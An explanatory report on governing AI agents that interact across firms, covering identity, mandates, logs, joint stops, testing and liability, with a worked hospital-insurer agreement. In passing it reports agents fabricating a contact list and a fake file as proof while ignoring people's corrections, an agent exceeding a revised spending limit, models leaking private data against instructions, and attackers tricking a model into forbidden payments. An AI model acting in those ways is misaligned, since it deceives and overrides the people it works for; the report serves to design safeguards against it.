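| Permitted actions | What may one agent ask of another, and in what form? | The triage agent passes on an invoice date as the date of damage |
| Shared record | Who keeps the evidence, and do the pieces fit together? | Investigators took almost five months to report on the Flash Crash |
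| Conflict rule | What happens when two agents' instructions clash? | A savings agent and a lending agent run up a customer's debt |
| Joint stop | Who can halt the exchange, and who restarts it? | OpenAI's staff restarted tests without knowing that the agents were communicating |
| Notice of changes | What must each side announce before changing its agent? | A vendor replaces a model months after a manager approved it |
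| Tests of the whole chain | Do the agents work together as well as separately? | Three hiring tools each pass a fairness check that the chain fails |
| Liability | Who pays for a loss, and who compensates the victim first? | Two firms' agents make a bad payment and each firm blames the other |

### Identity, mandate and delegation

Digital signatures can establish an agent's identity. The owner gives the agent a secret key, the agent signs each message with it, and the recipient checks the signature against a public key the owner has registered. Payment companies already offer a form of agent identity. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop and both banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues.

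An agent's identity is of little use unless it can be traced to a person or company. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Anyone who counted those agents' recommendations as independent opinions would be easy to fool.

Software has to check an agent's mandate when the agent acts, not only when it starts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

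Rules for delegation need to limit how much an agent's copies can commit in total, as well as what each copy may do. Suppose the assessment agent may commit $50,000 a day. If each of its ten copies inherits the full limit, together they can commit $500,000 a day without any copy exceeding its authority. The software that issues permissions has to divide the limit among the copies or make them all draw on one budget.

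### Requests and records

Agents make fewer mistakes about each other's requests if they have to use a form. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with a blank field for the departure airport, the booking agent asks for the airport before booking.

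A form that recorded only the date would not have caught the error in the roof claim, because 9 July is a valid date. The form would also need a field for the date's source. An entry that gave "repair invoice" as the source for the date of damage would look odd to a person, and software could reject it.

Two firms may also interpret the same term on a form differently. A builder might take "deadline" to mean the day work starts, while an insurer takes it to mean the day work ends, so the firms need common definitions.

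Records need sources for the same reason. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, when asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents then took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it was not real. A label showing who created the file, and from what, would have distinguished it from a genuine export.

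When agents from different firms interact, each firm can sign the log of its own agents' actions, and a shared case number can link the logs. A firm can't later change a signed entry unnoticed or deny having made it, though the entry may have been false from the start.

### Conflicts, stops, changes and tests

A single organisation can rank its own rules, so that a legal order outranks a company policy, which outranks a project team's permission. Two firms have no common superior, so they have to agree in advance what their agents will do in a conflict and which people will resolve it.

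A joint stop has to work even if one side's systems are down. The firms can give both agents permissions that lapse unless both firms renew them every few minutes. If either firm stops renewing them or the connection fails, both agents stop without needing to receive a message.

Replacing an agent's model can change how it interprets a message even if the message's format stays the same. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) recommends that contracts with AI vendors cover model updates and changes in behaviour. A firm that learns of a change from its vendor then has to tell its partners, or they will not know that their last joint test is out of date.

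Those tests should include corrupted messages, late replies and missing agents, to find out whether a fault spreads through the chain. The tests also need to be repeated, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. A second model is only a partial safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

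Liability is easiest to settle when it follows from the other terms. If one firm was required to announce a change and did not, the firms can argue about that duty instead of which agent "caused" the loss.

### Who can put the controls in place

Reid and colleagues list controls for each of the three settings. The table groups the main controls by element and fills in some gaps. Anything that no firm can supply alone is in bold.

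| Element | One organisation controls every agent | Several organisations share rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and principal | The firm's login system gives each agent an identity | **A common register of agents and principals** | **A widely trusted issuer, which does not yet exist** |
| Mandate and delegation | Software checks authority at every step | Each firm checks its own agents; **deals have a cancellation period** | Each firm limits what its agents may do with strangers |
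| Permitted actions | One set of forms | **Common forms and definitions** | Narrow tasks, with every message treated as untrusted |
| Record | One log of the whole chain | **Signed logs that fit together** | Each firm's own log |
| Conflicts and liability | Managers decide, and a named owner answers for the system | **An agreed arbitrator and division of losses** | General law |
| Stop | Stopping a lead agent stops its workers | **A pause across the shared platform** | **A halt across platforms, which nobody can order** |
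| Changes and tests | The firm tests the full system before each change | **Notice to partners and joint tests** | Testers play a hostile agent, and repeat this regularly |

An organisation that controls every agent can put all ten elements in place itself. The standards for identity and permissions are mature, so the main work is applying them. Testing is the weak point, because methods for evaluating whole systems of agents are still crude.

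Participants can set shared rules themselves, or a platform can make them a condition of entry. The platform route is quicker, and a small builder may have to accept the platform's terms. A platform can also watch for patterns that no participant can see, such as prices rising together.

In an open environment, a firm can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, or it can join voluntary standards and deal more freely with others that have joined. Joining standards depends on infrastructure that hardly exists. Websites had a similar problem proving their identity until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing certificates to almost anyone who ran a site. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. Withdrawing a certificate is also hard without a central provider. The usual solution is to issue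 certificates that expire quickly, but these work poorly for long-running agents.

An agent can inflate its reputation score by praising itself under many false identities, and language models that summarise reviews give praise too much weight. Platform operators have no forum for jointly ordering an emergency halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everybody's business.

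### An authorisation profile for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a written profile for every use of an agent. The profile's seven sections cover identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The authority section classifies actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For the payment agent, sending up to $5,000 might be permitted, sending more conditional on approval, and changing a customer's bank details prohibited.

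Agents that work together share one profile, so the insurer would write a single one for its claims pipeline. The profile handles mandates, permitted actions and changes inside a firm well, but is weaker on dealings between firms. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with different approval rules, and says it offers no universal way to resolve the conflict. It developed the profile through working groups, workshops and interviews, and calls it an early contribution. Practitioners evidently find the headings sensible, but no one has tested whether organisations that use them have fewer incidents.

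### Whose permissions apply

PwC proposes that when a senior agent calls a junior one, the junior agent keeps only its own permissions, so it gains no authority from its caller. This does not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own permissions on behalf of a caller that lacks them. If the triage agent, which may not pay anyone, asks the payment agent to send $4,000, the rule allows the payment because the payment agent has permission to make it.

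Under the World Economic Forum's stricter rule, an agent may do only what both it and its caller are permitted to do, so the triage agent's request would fail. PwC's general principle that the most restrictive permissions apply leads to the same result.

Taken literally, though, the stricter rule would also block the assessment agent, which cannot send money either. The insurer would need a separate permission for ordering payments, which it would give to the assessment agent but not the triage agent. Both rules are based on reasoning rather than trials.

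### Rules that software checks at every action

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) turn written rules into code in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. Their system, AgenticRei, intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent. It identifies who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, then blocks anything the rules do not permit. The language model plays no part in the decision, so if an attacker tricks the model into attempting a forbidden payment, AgenticRei still blocks it.

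Like ordinary permission software, AgenticRei can allow or block an action, but it also supports duties, waivers and priorities between rules. In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but approval from a named treasury authority overrides the ban. The payment then creates a duty to file a report within 15 days. This duty is waived for exempt customers. Raising the threshold for high-value payments requires changing a recorded policy, so an agent's authority is less likely to grow without anyone deciding it should.

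In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough to check every payment. The prototype only simulated credential checks, and the researchers had not finished connecting it to A2A or to commercial agent software. They measured speed and worked through examples but did not test whether such rules reduce harm in a working business.

The rules are also hard to write. As printed, the payments example has no rule permitting small payments without treasury approval, so the system would block them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic. The system can apply even a correct rule only to the facts it receives. AgenticRei would probably have allowed the roof payment, since the amount, the sender and the recorded date were all in order.

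### Proposals for agent identity

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues that an agent should present its own identity and proof of what its user has allowed, rather than log in as the user. Joshi and colleagues point out that the recipient still needs a rule about whose approval counts for a given action. For example, a hospital should not release a patient's records on its catering manager's approval, even if the signature is valid.

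Other proposals aim to make an agent's identity usable across different providers' systems. The World Economic Forum suggests an "agent passport" with machine-readable claims about an agent's authority and legal compliance. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certificates. Existing products mostly work within one provider's own systems. Google Cloud, for example, ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials cannot be used elsewhere.

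### An agreement between a hospital and an insurer

Suppose a hospital's agent asks a health insurer's agent to approve treatments. The terms and figures below are invented, and a real agreement would also have to follow the law on refusals and medical records.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Identity and principal | Each agent signs its messages with its own key. The hospital's head of admissions and the insurer's medical director answer for the two agents. |
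| Mandate | The hospital's agent may request only what a doctor has ordered, for up to 30 days or until the doctor cancels the order. The insurer's agent may approve listed treatments that cost up to $3,000 and meet the coverage rules. |
| Limits on delegation | Either agent may use others to search records or coverage rules. Only the two named agents may send requests or decisions. |
| Permitted actions | The agents may request, ask, answer, approve, or refer a case to a physician. Only an insurer's physician may refuse, after opening every document the request cites. |
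| Shared record | Each side keeps a signed log for six years under a common case number. Every clinical statement names its source and date. |
| Conflict rule | The latest original document outranks any summary. If the agents repeat the same question and answer, a nurse and a physician speak by phone within one working day. |
| Joint stop | Either side may stop all requests or one type. Staff handle waiting cases, urgent ones first. Both named owners must agree to a restart. |
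| Notice of changes | Each side gives ten working days' notice of a new model, new instructions or new coverage rules. |
| Tests | Before launch and before each such change takes effect, both agents process 200 past cases with known answers, 20 of them with planted errors. |
| Liability | A side that breaks a term pays for the loss. If both do, they pay half each. The insurer compensates the patient within ten working days, before the two sides settle. |

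A patient with back pain needs a $1,800 scan, which the insurer covers only after six weeks of physiotherapy. On 8 January the doctor writes "no physiotherapy yet". The patient then completes seven weeks at an outside clinic, which sends the hospital a letter as a scanned image. On 2 March the hospital's vendor replaces the model that searches patients' records. The new model misses scanned images, and the hospital does not tell the insurer about the change.

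On 9 March the hospital's agent requests the scan, reports that the patient has had no physiotherapy and cites the January note. The insurer's agent cannot approve the request under the coverage rules and is not allowed to refuse it, so it refers the case to a physician. The physician reads the summary and refuses the request without opening the note. The patient pays for the scan and complains.

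Without an agreement, the hospital could say that it had sent a request, and the insurer could say that it had applied its rules to what it received. Here the two signed logs match, so nobody can dispute what the request contained. The insurer should have covered the scan because the clinic's letter outranks the summary. The hospital failed to announce the new model, and the insurer's log shows that the physician never opened the note, which was dated 60 days before the request. Both sides broke a term, so the insurer refunds the patient $1,800 and recovers $900 from the hospital.

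The hospital also uses the logs to look for other victims, and finds 14 requests since 2 March that reported a treatment as not done. The two sides stop requests of that type while staff recheck the 14, and add scanned letters to the test cases before restarting.

The agreement did not prevent the wrongful refusal. The joint test might have, if the hospital had given notice and the 200 cases had included a scanned letter. The two sides therefore add a term requiring "not done" to be supported by a source less than 30 days old. Software can check this, and would have returned the request on 9 March.

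### Objections

Rules on identity, limits and logs are already useful when a firm's own agents hand work to one another, or when customers' agents contact the firm without prior arrangement. Reid and colleagues add that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build before many agents depend on existing practices. One objection is that such rules are premature, because firms still rarely connect their agents on purpose. A firm whose partners have no agents has no reason to draft a liability clause, and a detailed standard written now could fix the wrong things in place. The World Economic Forum expects to revise its own profile as the technology changes.

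Hospitals and insurers already have contracts covering payment, confidentiality and disputes, so the agreement above could be a short annex to them, with little new on liability and notice. It would still need new technical terms, because a general contract does not define what a blank field means or make software reject an expired mandate. Lawyers also resolve disputes under a general contract slowly, after the agents have acted. When the other agent belongs to a stranger, there may be no contract.

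Sharing records could expose private data, a serious concern with medical records. Instead, each side can keep its own log and give the other a short code computed from every entry. Any change to an entry changes its code, so the other side can detect tampering without seeing the contents. If an entry can only be "yes" or "no", the software has to mix in a secret random number, or the other side could find the answer by trying both. The hospital and the insurer would open the full entries only for a disputed case. Swift, the bank messaging network, ran a trial in 2025 in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

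The agents' messages may leak more than the logs. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which older models leaked private information roughly 40% of the time when summarising meetings, despite explicit instructions not to. Agents can work with placeholders such as "patient 1" while ordinary software inserts the real values for authorised recipients. The other side can still infer private information from a long series of answers and refusals, and there is only a partial remedy for this.

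The last objection is that writing rules down does not ensure that they are followed, and many organisations already have AI policies that they do not enforce. How much this matters depends on the term. Software can reject an unsigned message, a payment above the limit or a "not done" without a recent source. It cannot make a hospital announce a new model, although the insurer could require every message to carry the model's version number and reject messages with unfamiliar numbers. AgenticRei can record a duty and raise an alert when the deadline passes, but cannot make an agent carry it out. Similarly, the insurer's software could disable the refusal button until the physician opens the note, but could not make the physician read it.
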